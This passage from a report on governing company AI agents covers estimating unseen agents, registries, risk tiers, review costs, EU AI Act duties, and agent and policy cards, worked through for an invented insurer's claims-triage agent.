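The total levels off if σφ is smaller than δ. If σφ is larger, tools create new ones faster than old ones disappear, and the total grows exponentially however few employees there are. The paper's illustrative figures imply a σφ of 0.10. With a δ of 0.05, the number of existing tools grows by 5% a month, doubling in about 14 months even if employees make none. Raising δ to 0.15 stops the exponential growth, but the total still settles at ten tools per employee, ten times the level in the version without agents.

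These figures are not measurements, and Canale and Soulis know of no study that measures σ. A real company would also run out of budget or useful tasks long before exponential growth had gone far. The model is still a reason to search repeatedly, and to record each time how many tools have gone and whether a person or an agent made each new one. Finding an agent affects the equation only if somebody then retires it.

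### What commercial registries find

Commercial registries automate parts of this search and run them repeatedly. Microsoft launched Agent 365 in May 2026 at $15 per user per month. It lists agents from Microsoft's own platforms, and administrators can connect other platforms, such as Salesforce Agentforce or Databricks, to import their agents. In November, Microsoft (2026) began giving agents from more of these platforms their own identities in its sign-in system, which helps administrators tell them apart from people. The details available vary by platform, so some entries contain little information (Pozin and Baroudi, *What's New in Agent 365*, 2026).

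Customers had registered more than 50 million agents by 17 November. The registry also holds agents supplied by Microsoft and its partners, so this figure is not a count of the agents customers have built.

On laptops, Agent 365 recognises named products. At launch, its "Shadow AI" page covered only one, the personal agent OpenClaw. By late August it covered seven, according to Microsoft (2026), and required a premium licence and Microsoft's security software on each device. Nair (2026), in *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents In Microsoft 365 Admin Centre*, gives the number as 40 in late November. Coverage is improving fast, but a list of products will always lag behind new releases. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, wrote in June that Microsoft's new protections covered a "narrow but important" range of agents. Canale and Soulis found nothing in Microsoft's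 documentation about detecting agents that are not products.

Snyk, which sells security tools for software developers, concentrates on programmers' computers. One of its scanning tools reads the settings files where coding assistants list their MCP connections. Canale and Soulis report that Snyk examined nearly 10,000 developer environments and found at least one MCP server for 50.8% of developers. Snyk also says that security teams know of roughly a third of their organisation's AI footprint. That figure comes from customers of its own discovery product, who may have bought it because they suspected a gap, and it is weak evidence about claims handlers who build agents in a browser.

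Neither approach would reveal an agent that an employee runs from a personal account on a personal computer. A registry also can't import agents from a platform that the company uses without IT's knowledge. If an adjuster at the invented insurer forwards claim letters to a private mailbox, where an agent summarises them, the only trace inside the company is the forwarded mail.

### Estimating how many agents remain unseen

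An organisation with two overlapping lists of its agents can roughly estimate how many are on neither. Suppose the invented insurer's platform exports contain 2,000 agents and its staff declaration contains 1,200, with 800 on both. The insurer knows of 2,000 + 1,200 − 800 = 2,400 agents.

The declaration can be used to estimate how many agents the exports missed. The exports included 800 of the 1,200 declared agents, or two thirds. If they also include two thirds of all the insurer's agents, the 2,000 agents in the exports imply a total of 2,000 ÷ ⅔ = 3,000, which leaves 600 on neither list. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it and checking what share of a second catch is marked. With lists this long, chance alone would rarely change the estimated total by more than about 100.

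The assumptions affect the estimate much more than chance does. The calculation treats the lists as independent, so an agent in the exports is assumed to be no more likely than any other to be in the declaration. That is doubtful here, because a team that uses an agent openly on a company platform will probably declare it, while an employee who runs one from a personal account may not. If so, the declared agents are the ones that are easy to find, the exports look more complete than they are, and the true total is above 3,000.

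It is possible to work out how much this matters. The exports contain 1,200 agents that nobody declared, and staff declared 400 that are not in the exports. The number on neither list is

θ × (1,200 × 400) ÷ 800 = 600 × θ

where θ compares the odds that staff declare an exported agent with the odds that they declare any other. If the lists are independent, θ is 1 and the answer is 600. If an exported agent has twice the odds, 1,200 agents are unseen and the total is 3,600. Two lists can't reveal θ, but a third list or a very thorough search of one department would give some idea of it.

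Poor matching, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. If the insurer failed to recognise 100 of the shared agents because they had different names, the true overlap would be 700 and the estimated total about 3,430. Two lists that cover different kinds of agent, such as platform exports and laptop scans, would barely overlap and could produce a total that is far too high. Once the insurer has checked the matches by hand, it should treat 600 as a low estimate.

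### Employee privacy, and whether to inform or block

Searching for agents also means monitoring the people who use them. For each agent on a laptop, Microsoft records the user, the device and the times of the first sighting and latest update. Canale and Soulis point out that hourly findings build up into a timeline of when each person works with an agent, even if the detector never reads a prompt. Leaving out names does not make a report anonymous, because a laptop usually belongs to one person.

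They argue that, under EU data protection law, a private employer would normally rely on its legitimate interest in securing its systems. Consent is a poor basis because employees can rarely refuse freely. They advise employers to assume that hourly scanning needs a formal impact assessment. In France, employers must tell staff about such monitoring beforehand, and those with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council. Canale and Soulis recommend an initial phase without on-screen notices, to measure false alarms, but under these rules the employer could not keep that phase secret. The employer also needs to decide how long to keep the findings and who may search them.

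When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it notifies the user but doesn't block the agent. The notice lists the tools it found and links to the company's policy. The user has to tick a box to close the notice, which reappears at every scan until the agent is gone. Like Goss at Gartner, Canale and Soulis expect blocking to push employees towards tools that the company can't see. They cite a model by Dare Bello and John Hastings in which prohibition left nearly as much risk as baseline measures. That result depends on the model's assumptions, however, and blocking seemed to work at one organisation in the Australian interviews. Canale and Soulis tested whether their program finds agents, but they didn't test whether the notice changes anyone's behaviour. People could easily get used to ticking the box on an hourly notice without reading it.

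Microsoft designed its discovery process so that, according to deployment guidance quoted by Canale and Soulis, "end users are not notified or affected". A company can then use Intune to restrict an unwanted app. Microsoft says that a device with the app installed loses access to protected company systems, even while the agent is idle, until the employee removes the app and the device passes a new check. An administrator can add a message explaining why. This is a severe penalty for an app that somebody installed and forgot. In the current preview, administrators can't restrict editor extensions or standalone program files this way.

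The choice between notifying the user and blocking the agent should depend on how much harm the agent could do before the user responds to a notice. At the invented insurer, a notice is enough for an unapproved writing assistant. An agent that sends customers' medical files to an unknown provider justifies an immediate block, along with an explanation and an approved alternative. If a low-code agent runs in the cloud on a schedule, nobody is there to read an on-screen notice, so the insurer has to contact the agent's owner. For some of the agents it finds, the insurer will not know who the owner is.

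## Keeping the inventory: owners, risk tiers, retirement and official requirements

An agent without a known owner still belongs in the inventory, because somebody has to decide whether it should keep running. An inventory built from a search starts going out of date immediately, as staff build new agents, change existing ones and abandon others. Keeping it accurate requires a short entry for each agent and a routine for updating that entry until the agent is retired.

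### What an entry contains

Eight fields are enough to start with. The table fills them in for the invented insurer's triage agent.

| Field | Triage agent's entry | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AG-0417 | Which agent to switch off when two are called "Claims helper" |
| Owner and deputy | The claims supervisor; a senior handler on her team | Whom to call about a problem, and who may change or stop the agent |
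| Purpose | Sorts new claims into queues | Whether a proposed new use needs fresh approval |
| Platform | The company's low-code platform | Where to switch the agent off, and whether a fault in one vendor's software affects it |
| Status | Live | Whether the agent's access should still exist |
| Data class | Customers' medical and financial records | Who may use the agent, and whether privacy staff need to see it |
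| Tier | High | How closely to review the agent |
| Review date | 1 March 2027 | When somebody must next confirm the other seven fields |

The best identifier is the agent's own sign-in account, if it has one. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving every agent its own identity and keys, which would let an investigator trace a log line directly to the agent's inventory entry. The triage agent signs in as the supervisor, so the insurer has to give it its own code.

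The owner should be a named person, not a department, who understands the task and has the authority to stop the agent. For the triage agent, that means somebody in claims rather than in IT. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly argues that proving human oversight to a regulator takes a named reviewer with the authority to decide and a route for escalating problems, and that an organisation chart proves little. If nobody claims an agent, the insurer can make the head of the department whose data the agent uses its temporary owner, with a deadline to adopt it or retire it.

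Somebody has to keep every field in the inventory correct, and a field that takes one minute to check adds 40 hours to a full review of 2,400 agents. Details of tools and limits can go on the agent card instead. Banks have kept similar inventories of their statistical models for years. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says the amount of detail will vary with the complexity of the model, and calls for enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all the models together.

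### From registration to retirement

An entry passes through up to six stages:

1. Registration. The builder or the platform creates the entry, with the status "proposed". A platform can fill in the identifier and the builder's name, but a person has to supply the purpose and the deputy.
2. Approval. Somebody other than the builder checks the tier and the agent's access, then changes the status to "live". The Federal Reserve's description of a good model reviewer suits this job too: enough expertise to judge the work, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get things changed.
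3. Change. A new tool, new data, a new group of users or more autonomy reopens the entry, and a reviewer reconsiders the tier. Rewording the instructions can change an agent's behaviour just as much, but nobody has time to review every edit. The platform can save each version and alert a reviewer only when a connection or permission changes.
4. Periodic review. The owner confirms that the company still needs the agent and that its access still fits the task. A reviewer compares the entry with the live agent.
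5. Transfer. When the owner leaves or changes jobs, the deputy takes over until a new owner accepts the agent. The new owner tests it and moves its connections off the old owner's account before IT closes that account.
6. Retirement. The owner shuts the agent down, removes its access and marks the entry "retired".

Periodic review matters because an agent's surroundings change even when the agent does not. In the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical procurement example, the organisation checks the agent's permissions only at deployment. Other agents later come to rely on its output and trust its actions, which makes its excessive access more dangerous than it was at approval.

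The review process should also specify what happens to an agent if its owner doesn't reply. Suspending the agent is safer than deleting it, since anyone who depends on it will complain and an administrator can switch it back on. But suspending an agent that routes injury claims could hurt people, so the reviewer should call the deputy first.

Transfers work best when personnel records trigger them. The invented insurer's personnel department already knows when the supervisor resigns or moves to marketing, and its system can report every job change to whoever runs the inventory. This is much safer than relying on the supervisor to remember the agent during her last week.

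To retire an agent, the owner first finds out which people and agents still use it, then disables its triggers and revokes its keys, accounts and tool connections. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in guidance on agents for government bodies, warns that slow or insecure decommissioning can leave access in place and allow unintended activity. Shared credentials are a common complication. If the triage agent is being retired and shares a key with a reporting agent, the reporting agent needs a new key before the owner revokes the old one. Revoking the shared key first would break the reporting agent, and keeping it would preserve the retired agent's access.

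Some agents also have stored memory, which is information they keep from one run to the next. The triage agent might have saved notes about customers' injuries to help it recognise repeat claims. Deleting the agent may not delete those notes, particularly if they are in a separate database. The Digital Transformation Agency advises defining the scope, retention, origin and deletion of such memory. This is much easier when the agent goes live than after its builder has left. The insurer may have to keep the agent's logs for longer than its memory, so deleting everything along with the agent would also be a mistake.

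A retired agent's entry should stay in the inventory. If the agent's key turns up in a log a year later, the entry shows what the agent was and who was supposed to have removed its access.

### Sorting agents by risk

A risk tier determines how much attention an agent gets. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists factors that affect an agent's risk. Four of them are useful for a first sorting: reversibility, data sensitivity, write access and autonomy.

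Reversibility is how easily somebody can undo what the agent did. An agent can reschedule a meeting it put in the wrong slot, but it can't take back an email to a customer. Reversibility depends on the consequences of an action as well as the record of it. Moving an injury claim back to the right queue takes seconds, but the customer may already have waited a week.

Data sensitivity covers personal and confidential information, and IMDA considers the risk greater if the agent can store that information between sessions. An agent without write access can't corrupt a database, but it can still leak what it reads. Data sensitivity, write access and reversibility affect how bad a failure would be. IMDA treats autonomy as affecting how likely a failure is, because an agent that follows a fixed procedure is more predictable than one that uses its own judgement.

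Adding up scores for the four properties can rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose each property gets 1 to 3 points, with 3 the riskiest. An agent that pays suppliers by a fixed procedure might get 3 for reversibility, 3 for write access, 1 for data and 1 for autonomy, a total of 8. An agent that uses its own judgement to tag confidential documents might get 1, 2, 3 and 3, a total of 9, even if anyone can remove the tags. The tagging agent ranks higher, although the payment agent can lose money that the company will never recover.

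Simple rules avoid this. The invented insurer uses three tiers:

- High: the agent can do something hard to undo without a person's approval, or it handles sensitive data and changes records on its own.
- Medium: the agent reads sensitive data or makes changes that are easy to undo, but does not meet either test for the high tier.
- Low: the agent reads ordinary internal information and hands its results to a person.

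The triage agent is in the high tier because it reads medical files and changes claims records without anyone's approval. If it instead suggested a queue for a handler to confirm, it would move to the medium tier. Tiers can give builders a reason to ask for less access, because a less powerful agent gets a lighter review.

IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, a company that sells automation software, uses an agent to handle its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, how easily it could be reversed, and whether a person could realistically review the work. The agent handles the lowest-risk tier, 60% of requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which includes security changes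 and new software releases.

Dayos puts "access requests" in the lowest tier and "permission modifications" in the highest, but the boundary between them is not obvious. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but the employee may already have read the files. Dayos sells the product in its example and gives no error rates, but the example does show that one agent can take actions in several tiers. An inventory entry has only one tier, which should reflect the most dangerous action the agent can take.

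Sorting agents one at a time can also miss risks they create together. The Federal Reserve tells banks to consider how their models depend on one another and whether several rely on the same data or assumptions. IMDA added the complexity of the whole system to its risk factors in May 2026. At the invented insurer, if the agent that sets payments relies on dates that another agent extracts from claim forms, the extracting agent should be in the payment agent's tier, even though its only task looks harmless.

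### What the reviews cost

If the invented insurer spends 10 hours reviewing each of its 2,400 agents, it needs 24,000 hours. At 1,600 working hours a year, an annual review would occupy 15 people full time. Tiers make the work much cheaper:

| Tier | Share of agents | Agents | Time for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | 120 | 10 hours | 1,200 |
| Medium | 25% | 600 | 2 hours | 1,200 |
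| Low | 70% | 1,680 | 6 minutes | 168 |
| All | 100% | 2,400 | | 2,568 |

The total of about 2,570 hours is the work of 1.6 people. This total depends mainly on how many agents are in the high tier. If the insurer's agents were split in the same proportions as Dayos's requests (10% high tier, 30% medium tier), the reviews would take 3,984 hours, or the work of about 2.5 people. Neither figure includes the agent owners' time or the extra reviews that follow a change.

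Six minutes is enough to confirm that the owner still works there, that the purpose is the same and that the agent has no new tools. It is not enough to read the instructions closely or test the agent, so the quicker scheme depends on agents being in the right tiers. If 2% of the low-tier agents belong in the high tier, about 34 agents are misclassified. With the 120 already in the high tier, that would mean more than a fifth of the insurer's high-risk agents get only a six-minute check.

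This can happen in several ways. A builder who chooses the tier has a reason to choose a low one. An agent may also have gained a tool since the last review. Some agents look harmless on any checklist, like the Meta agent that could post on an internal forum.

The insurer can test the tiers by reviewing a random sample. Reviewing 84 low-tier agents, or 5% of them, for two hours each takes another 168 hours. If 2% of the low-tier agents are in the wrong tier, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.98⁸⁴, or about 82%. If the sample includes none, up to about 3.5% of the tier, or roughly 60 agents, could still be misclassified. The sample is therefore better for testing the sorting rules than for finding individual misclassified agents. To find those, the insurer can compare every low-tier entry with the platform's list of connected tools and flag any agent that can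 change records. Once set up, this check takes little work and covers all 1,680 low-tier agents.

The full review would also have weaknesses. Fifteen people who spend most of the year on meeting summarisers and document finders may stop paying attention before they reach the payment agent. IMDA warns of similar fatigue among people who must continuously approve agents' actions. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may only need to identify and monitor immaterial models and watch for conditions that would make them material.

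### Approval before use, or registration afterwards

A company can require approval before an agent goes live, or let staff publish agents and register them afterwards. The main argument for prior approval is that some harm is permanent. If an agent shows health records to the wrong colleague on its first day, a review in the second week can't undo the disclosure. Refusing an agent is also easier before a department depends on it. The Federal Reserve's guidance says that validation of a bank's models generally comes before their first use.

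But prior approval can create a queue. Suppose staff at the invented insurer submit 100 agents a month and each needs a two-hour review. One full-time reviewer has about 133 hours a month, enough for 66 agents, so after six months about 200 are waiting. Some builders will give up, and others may turn to personal accounts that the insurer can't see. The reviewer also has to judge each agent with no record of its use, and the builder may not yet know what colleagues will ask it to do.

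Registering agents afterwards avoids the queue and keeps more of them visible to the company. Reviewers can look at what each agent has done and ignore those nobody uses. But builders have little reason to fill in a form once their agent works, and the company accepts some risk until they do. None of the official guidance discussed here measures which approach leads to fewer incidents or fewer shadow agents.

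It makes sense for most companies to combine them. The platform registers every agent when its builder publishes it, low-tier agents go live at once, and high-tier agents wait for approval. This only works if the platform assigns the provisional tier based on the agent's actual connections, since a builder could otherwise avoid the approval step by selecting "low". In urgent cases, the Federal Reserve allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete, while limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. A company could do the same for agents by granting provisional approval that expires after 30 days.

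Registration is more reliable if unregistered agents can't work. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends denying access to any agent or key that is missing from the registry, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running. Software vendors can enforce a similar rule. Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026) said agents registered only through an older interface would stop working unless somebody registered them again before 15 June. The change did not apply to agents built in Copilot Studio or Foundry, Microsoft's own tools for building agents.

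If the insurer blocks unregistered agents, a clerical error in the registry can stop an agent that customers depend on. The block also can't recognise an agent that uses a person's sign-in, as the triage agent does, so the insurer must first give its agents their own accounts.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops an AI system, and a deployer, which uses one under its own authority. A company that builds an agent for its own use may be both. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, mostly those used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III or built into products covered by Annex I. Annex III includes recruitment, as well as risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. An agent that set health premiums at the invented insurer would be high-risk, but one that sorts claims for burst pipes probably would not.

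The legal category therefore differs from the insurer's own high tier. An agent that pays suppliers could cause serious losses without being high-risk under the Act, and a read-only agent that ranks job applicants could be high-risk under it. A company in the EU needs to record both classifications.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed most of the high-risk rules. The dates are now as follows:

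| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Take measures to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Explain certain high-risk decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026, with the doubt described below |
| Deployers' duties for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Deployers' duties for high-risk systems in Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |

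Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the delay covers deployers as well as providers. The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI has not been delayed. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that this duty falls on the provider of any system designed to interact directly with people, whatever its risk class, unless it is obvious from the context that they are dealing with AI. If the insurer built an agent that chats with customers, it could already have this duty.

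The deployers' duties are in *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission. A deployer of a high-risk system must:

- follow the provider's instructions and, where it controls the input data, make sure that the data is relevant and representative;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a risk as the Act defines it, and report serious incidents;
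- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at the workplace, and tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

Financial institutions can meet the general monitoring duty by following their sector's internal governance rules, and they keep the logs with the records those rules already require.

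Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also gives some people a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the starting date as 2 August 2026. That page predates the July amendment, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendment left the Act's general starting date unchanged except for provisions with their own dates, and Article 86 does not appear among the postponed provisions. The right therefore seems to be in force, but its practical effect is unclear until December 2027, when the rules that classify a system as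 high-risk begin to apply.

High-risk systems already in use when the rules start are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. This exemption will be hard to apply to low-code agents, because their owners can quickly rewrite the instructions. A company relying on it will need to show when each agent went live and what has changed since, so it has good reason to keep old versions of each inventory entry.

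Article 26 doesn't require a company to keep an inventory of its agents. Public authorities that deploy high-risk systems have a narrower duty to register them in an EU database. But in practice, a company with 2,400 agents could hardly carry out its duties for the high-risk ones without a list that identifies them.

### What official guidance advises

The other official texts discussed here are guidance and do not require private companies to keep an agent inventory. Industry-specific rules may go further. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, for example, requires financial firms to keep inventories of their IT assets, and a supervisor could reasonably expect those to include agents.

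The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance of May 2026 comes closest to asking for an inventory, as it advises organisations to keep a registry of agents and deny access to any that are not on it. Agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK co-wrote the guidance, so it is likely to influence what security auditors ask for. It also advises organisations to classify agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require a person's approval for high-impact ones. Its most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this literally would have almost nothing in its high-risk tier, and the invented insurer would have to retire the triage agent or keep it away from medical files. Many companies will ignore that advice, but they will then have to explain why a sensitive task needs an agent.

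Singapore's framework is more accommodating. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, presented the original version in January as guidance for organisations that build or buy agents. The May update names agent sprawl as a risk and adds company case studies. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the update also recommends managing changes carefully, so that a small modification does not have large effects elsewhere, and monitoring how often human reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. At the invented insurer, a reviewer who approves every agent within seconds is probably not reading the entries.

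Australia's agentic addendum extends an existing technical standard for government agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency describes the addendum as best-practice guidance. Besides its advice on memory and decommissioning, it calls for clear accountability and measures to prevent uncontrolled deployment. Private companies can also borrow from it.

The US standards agency NIST published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It recommends that organizations have a way to inventory their AI systems and procedures for retiring them. The framework covers AI in general rather than agents specifically, and NIST began separate work on agent security and identity in early 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance refers readers to the 2023 framework but warns that standards for securing agents are still immature.

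Bank regulation offers the longest precedent for an inventory of this kind, but it is weaker than it first appears. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with a revised version, meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It calls a model inventory "common industry practice" but sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. The guidance covers credit-scoring models but excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly, so banks must work out suitable controls for these themselves. OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), from the regulator of US national banks, says that the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

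## Writing an agent card and keeping it accurate

The hypothetical insurer's inventory entry records that the triage agent exists and who is responsible for it. A new owner also needs to know how the agent works, and a security analyst needs to know what it could damage. An agent card holds these details in a standard format, which makes agents easy to compare.

The agent card format comes from documents about AI models. A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describes one trained model: its intended use, how its developers tested it, how well it performed and where it fails. A system card covers a whole product built on a model, including its risks and the measures against them. Model cards are little help to the insurer, because an agent that sorts claims and an agent that pays suppliers would have the same card if they ran on the same model.

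Those agents differ because of what surrounds the model: their tools, connected agents, permissions and level of autonomy. An agent's behaviour is also easier to change than a model's, because the agent's owner can reword its instructions at any time.

In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found no standard way to document agents. They devised a card with 33 fields, from the underlying model to the shutdown procedures, and filled it in for 67 systems. Those cards describe products to outsiders such as buyers and policymakers. A company that documents its own agents has to record other things, such as which employee can switch the agent off.

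### The fields and who reads them

Elsayed and Jones propose a card for this purpose, based on their interviews. They expect executives to read it for ownership and overall risk, and builders and security staff to use the technical detail. Their fields divide up roughly as follows:

- Executives and risk managers use the owner, the developer, the risk assessment and the autonomy level. The developer may be a vendor, or a colleague who has since moved on but can still explain how the agent works.
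- Security staff use the interacting entities (tools, MCP connections and other agents), the direct abilities (what the agent can do with them, such as change a record) and the evidence of least privilege.
- Builders use the inputs and outputs when they connect another agent to this one. Privacy staff can use the same field to see where personal data goes.
- Employees who work with the agent use the expected behaviours to distinguish a fault from a normal result. The card also helps them check that a "Claims helper" is the approved one and not somebody's experiment.

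Elsayed and Jones suggest grading autonomy with terms such as "semi autonomous" and "fully autonomous". The L1 to L5 scale is more useful on a card because each level specifies what the user still does.

Evidence of least privilege is the hardest field to fill in. Elsayed and Jones don't specify what counts as evidence, and the builder's word is not enough. A better start is to list the systems the agent can open next to those it has opened. Suppose the triage agent can sign in to nine systems and has used four of them in the past 90 days. Its access to the other five is a candidate for removal, except for any system it needs for a yearly task.

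However, an agent may use systems it doesn't need. One of the four systems holds medical files, but the agent can sort claims without them because the claim form has a box for injuries. A reviewer therefore has to compare the list with the agent's purpose. After the insurer reduces the agent's access, somebody can try to open a medical file with the agent's account and record the refusal on the card.

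Other templates include useful fields that are not on Elsayed and Jones's list. The US Department of Energy (DOE) has one for the Genesis Mission, its programme for using AI in science. DOE's *Agent Card Template* calls the card the basic unit of documentation for agents. DOE's *Transformational AI and Data* says the card covers intended uses, limitations, safety, and how to call the agent and sign in to it, so that people and other agents can decide whether the agent suits a task.

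DOE guidance for project teams also mentions memory, evaluation, human oversight and side effects. Side effects should have their own field because a list of abilities can understate the consequences of an action. For example, changing a claim's queue sounds trivial but can make an injured customer wait. Under the same guidance, completing a demonstration is not enough to make an agent ready for reuse. The agent should also have an owner, a version, documented permissions, evaluation evidence, known limitations and a plan for support and retirement.

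Urteaga-Reyesvera and Lopez Murphy (2025), in *Agent Cards*, take an approach closer to software engineering. Their card is a machine-readable file that starts with the agent's version number and covers its behaviour, memory, tools, communication protocols and governance. Their example lists a risk, the leaking of personal information, with its mitigations, such as strict limits on access. It also records where the logs go and how to return to an earlier version. The rollback entry is worth copying because, if an edit to the instructions makes the triage agent misroute injury claims, whoever is on call needs to know how to undo it.

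### Disclosure cards, A2A cards and Policy Cards

The name "agent card" is ambiguous. In the A2A protocol it means a file that other agents read, and a buyer who asks a vendor for an agent card may receive one of those. The documents described so far are better called disclosure cards when there is a risk of confusion. A Policy Card is a list of permitted and forbidden actions that software can enforce. All of them can cover the same point about the invented insurer's triage agent, which is how it treats injury claims. The disclosure card puts it in a sentence for people:

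> Expected behaviour: sends any claim that involves an injury to a senior handler. Does not approve, reject or pay claims.

If the insurer wanted another department's agent to pass claims to this one, the triage agent would also need an A2A card. Part of it might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Claims triage",
  "description": "Chooses a queue for a new claim.",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "skills": [{
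    "id": "choose-queue",
    "name": "Choose a queue",
    "description": "Takes a claim form and returns a queue. Injury claims go to a senior handler.",
    "tags": ["claims", "triage"],
    "examples": ["Choose a queue for this burst pipe claim."]
  }]
}
```

*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists the 14 agent card fields in version 1.0 of the A2A protocol. Eight are required: the four in the extract, plus the agent's address, its technical capabilities and its default input and output formats. The optional fields include the organisation that provides the agent, the ways to sign in and a digital signature. There is no field for the agent's autonomy level, the employee responsible for it or the data it can reach. A card can therefore be complete and valid without indicating how much damage the agent could do.

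An organisation usually publishes the file at a standard location on its web server. The calling agent fetches it, adds its text to the model's input and decides whether to hand over a task, without a person reviewing the card. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how an agent can match each part of a job to the most suitable card, without fixed rules for assigning work. The wording of a card's description therefore affects which tasks its agent receives. If the triage agent's card read "handles claims", other agents might send it complaints and requests for payment. The guide's sample card uses an older file name and older field names than version 1.0, so a builder who copies it may produce a card that current software can't find or read.

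Public A2A cards are still rare. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards, about one per 116,000 domains. Such a search would miss cards on companies' internal networks, so it is weak evidence of how many companies use the protocol internally.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a card can conform to the standard without a signature. A valid signature shows who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, but a firm can validly sign a card that exaggerates what its agent does. A2A also does not cover the legal relationship between the two organisations. Before the insurer's agent sends claims to another firm's agent, the insurer needs a contract with that firm and needs to run some tests of its own.

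Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a file of rules for each deployed agent. A rule names an action, what it applies to, the conditions and one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation to a person. Here is an extract for the triage agent, loosely modelled on Mavračić's example of an assistant that sorts patients by urgency:

| Action | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `set_queue_fast` | `policy_in_force == true AND injury_reported == false` | `allow` |
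| `set_queue_fast` | `injury_reported == true` | `deny` |
| `set_queue_senior` | `true` | `allow` |
| `open_medical_file` | `true` | `deny` |
| Anything that no other rule covers | `true` | `require_escalation` |

The last row matters because rules can easily leave gaps. Mavračić prints three rules for a British bank's payments agent. They allow payments of up to £2,000 to a known payee if the other checks are clear, and escalate payments of £1,000 or more to a new payee. They deny a payment if, for example, the customer has not passed an identity check. A payment of £500 to a new payee that passes every check matches none of the three. These are only selected rules, and the full card may cover that case, but any such card needs a default for actions that match no rule. Rules can also overlap. A risky payment to somebody under sanctions matches both "escalate" and "deny", so the card also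 has to state which takes priority.

A rule's reliability also depends on where its facts come from. If the claimant ticks a box for injuries, a separate program can check the box before the claim proceeds. But if the agent's model decides whether the description mentions an injury, the rule won't stop a claim if the model misses the injury.

Besides rules, a Policy Card covers logging, performance targets and time-limited exceptions, each with a named approver. A validation program checks the card for missing sections and for contradictions such as an end date before the start date, but it cannot detect a well-formed rule that is wrong. Mavračić wants compliance staff to write the card, so that whoever deploys the agent only has to make the agent conform to it. That would suit low-code agents, since a claims supervisor who deploys one is unlikely to know much data protection law. But a Policy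 Card is only a document unless software enforces it, and until the insurer has such software, its time is better spent on disclosure cards.

### The triage agent's completed card

The invented insurer's disclosure card combines Elsayed and Jones's fields with several from the other templates. The right-hand column shows who or what keeps each entry current.

| Field | Entry | Kept current by |
|---|---|---|
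| Agent and version | AG-0417, version 1.4.0 | Platform |
| Owner and deputy | The claims supervisor; a senior handler on her team | Owner |
| Developer | The claims supervisor, on the company's low-code platform | Platform |
| Purpose | Get simple claims settled quickly and injury claims to an experienced person | Owner |
| Autonomy level | L5. An arriving form starts each run, and nobody approves the result | Reviewer |
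| Inputs and outputs | Takes claim forms and policy records; produces a queue for each claim | Platform |
| Interacting entities | Shared mailbox, policy database, claims system, medical files, fraud-checking agent | Platform |
| Direct abilities | Reads mail, policies and medical files; changes a claim's queue; sends claims to the fraud-checking agent | Platform |
| Side effects | A claim in the wrong queue can wait a week | Owner |
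| Memory | Keeps nothing between runs | Platform |
| Expected behaviour | Sends any claim that involves an injury to a senior handler. Does not approve, reject or pay claims | Owner |
| Evidence of least privilege | Not met. Signs in as the supervisor, whose account opens nine systems. Used four in 90 days, including medical files, which it does not need. Own account due by 15 January 2027 | Platform and reviewer |
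| Risk assessment | High tier. Most serious likely failure: an injury claim in the fast queue | Reviewer |
| Test results | Of 300 old claims, 291 went to the right queue. Of the 40 that involved an injury, 2 went to the fast queue | Reviewer |
| Known limitations | Can miss an injury that appears only in a photograph. Vendor has published no tests against planted instructions | Owner and reviewer |
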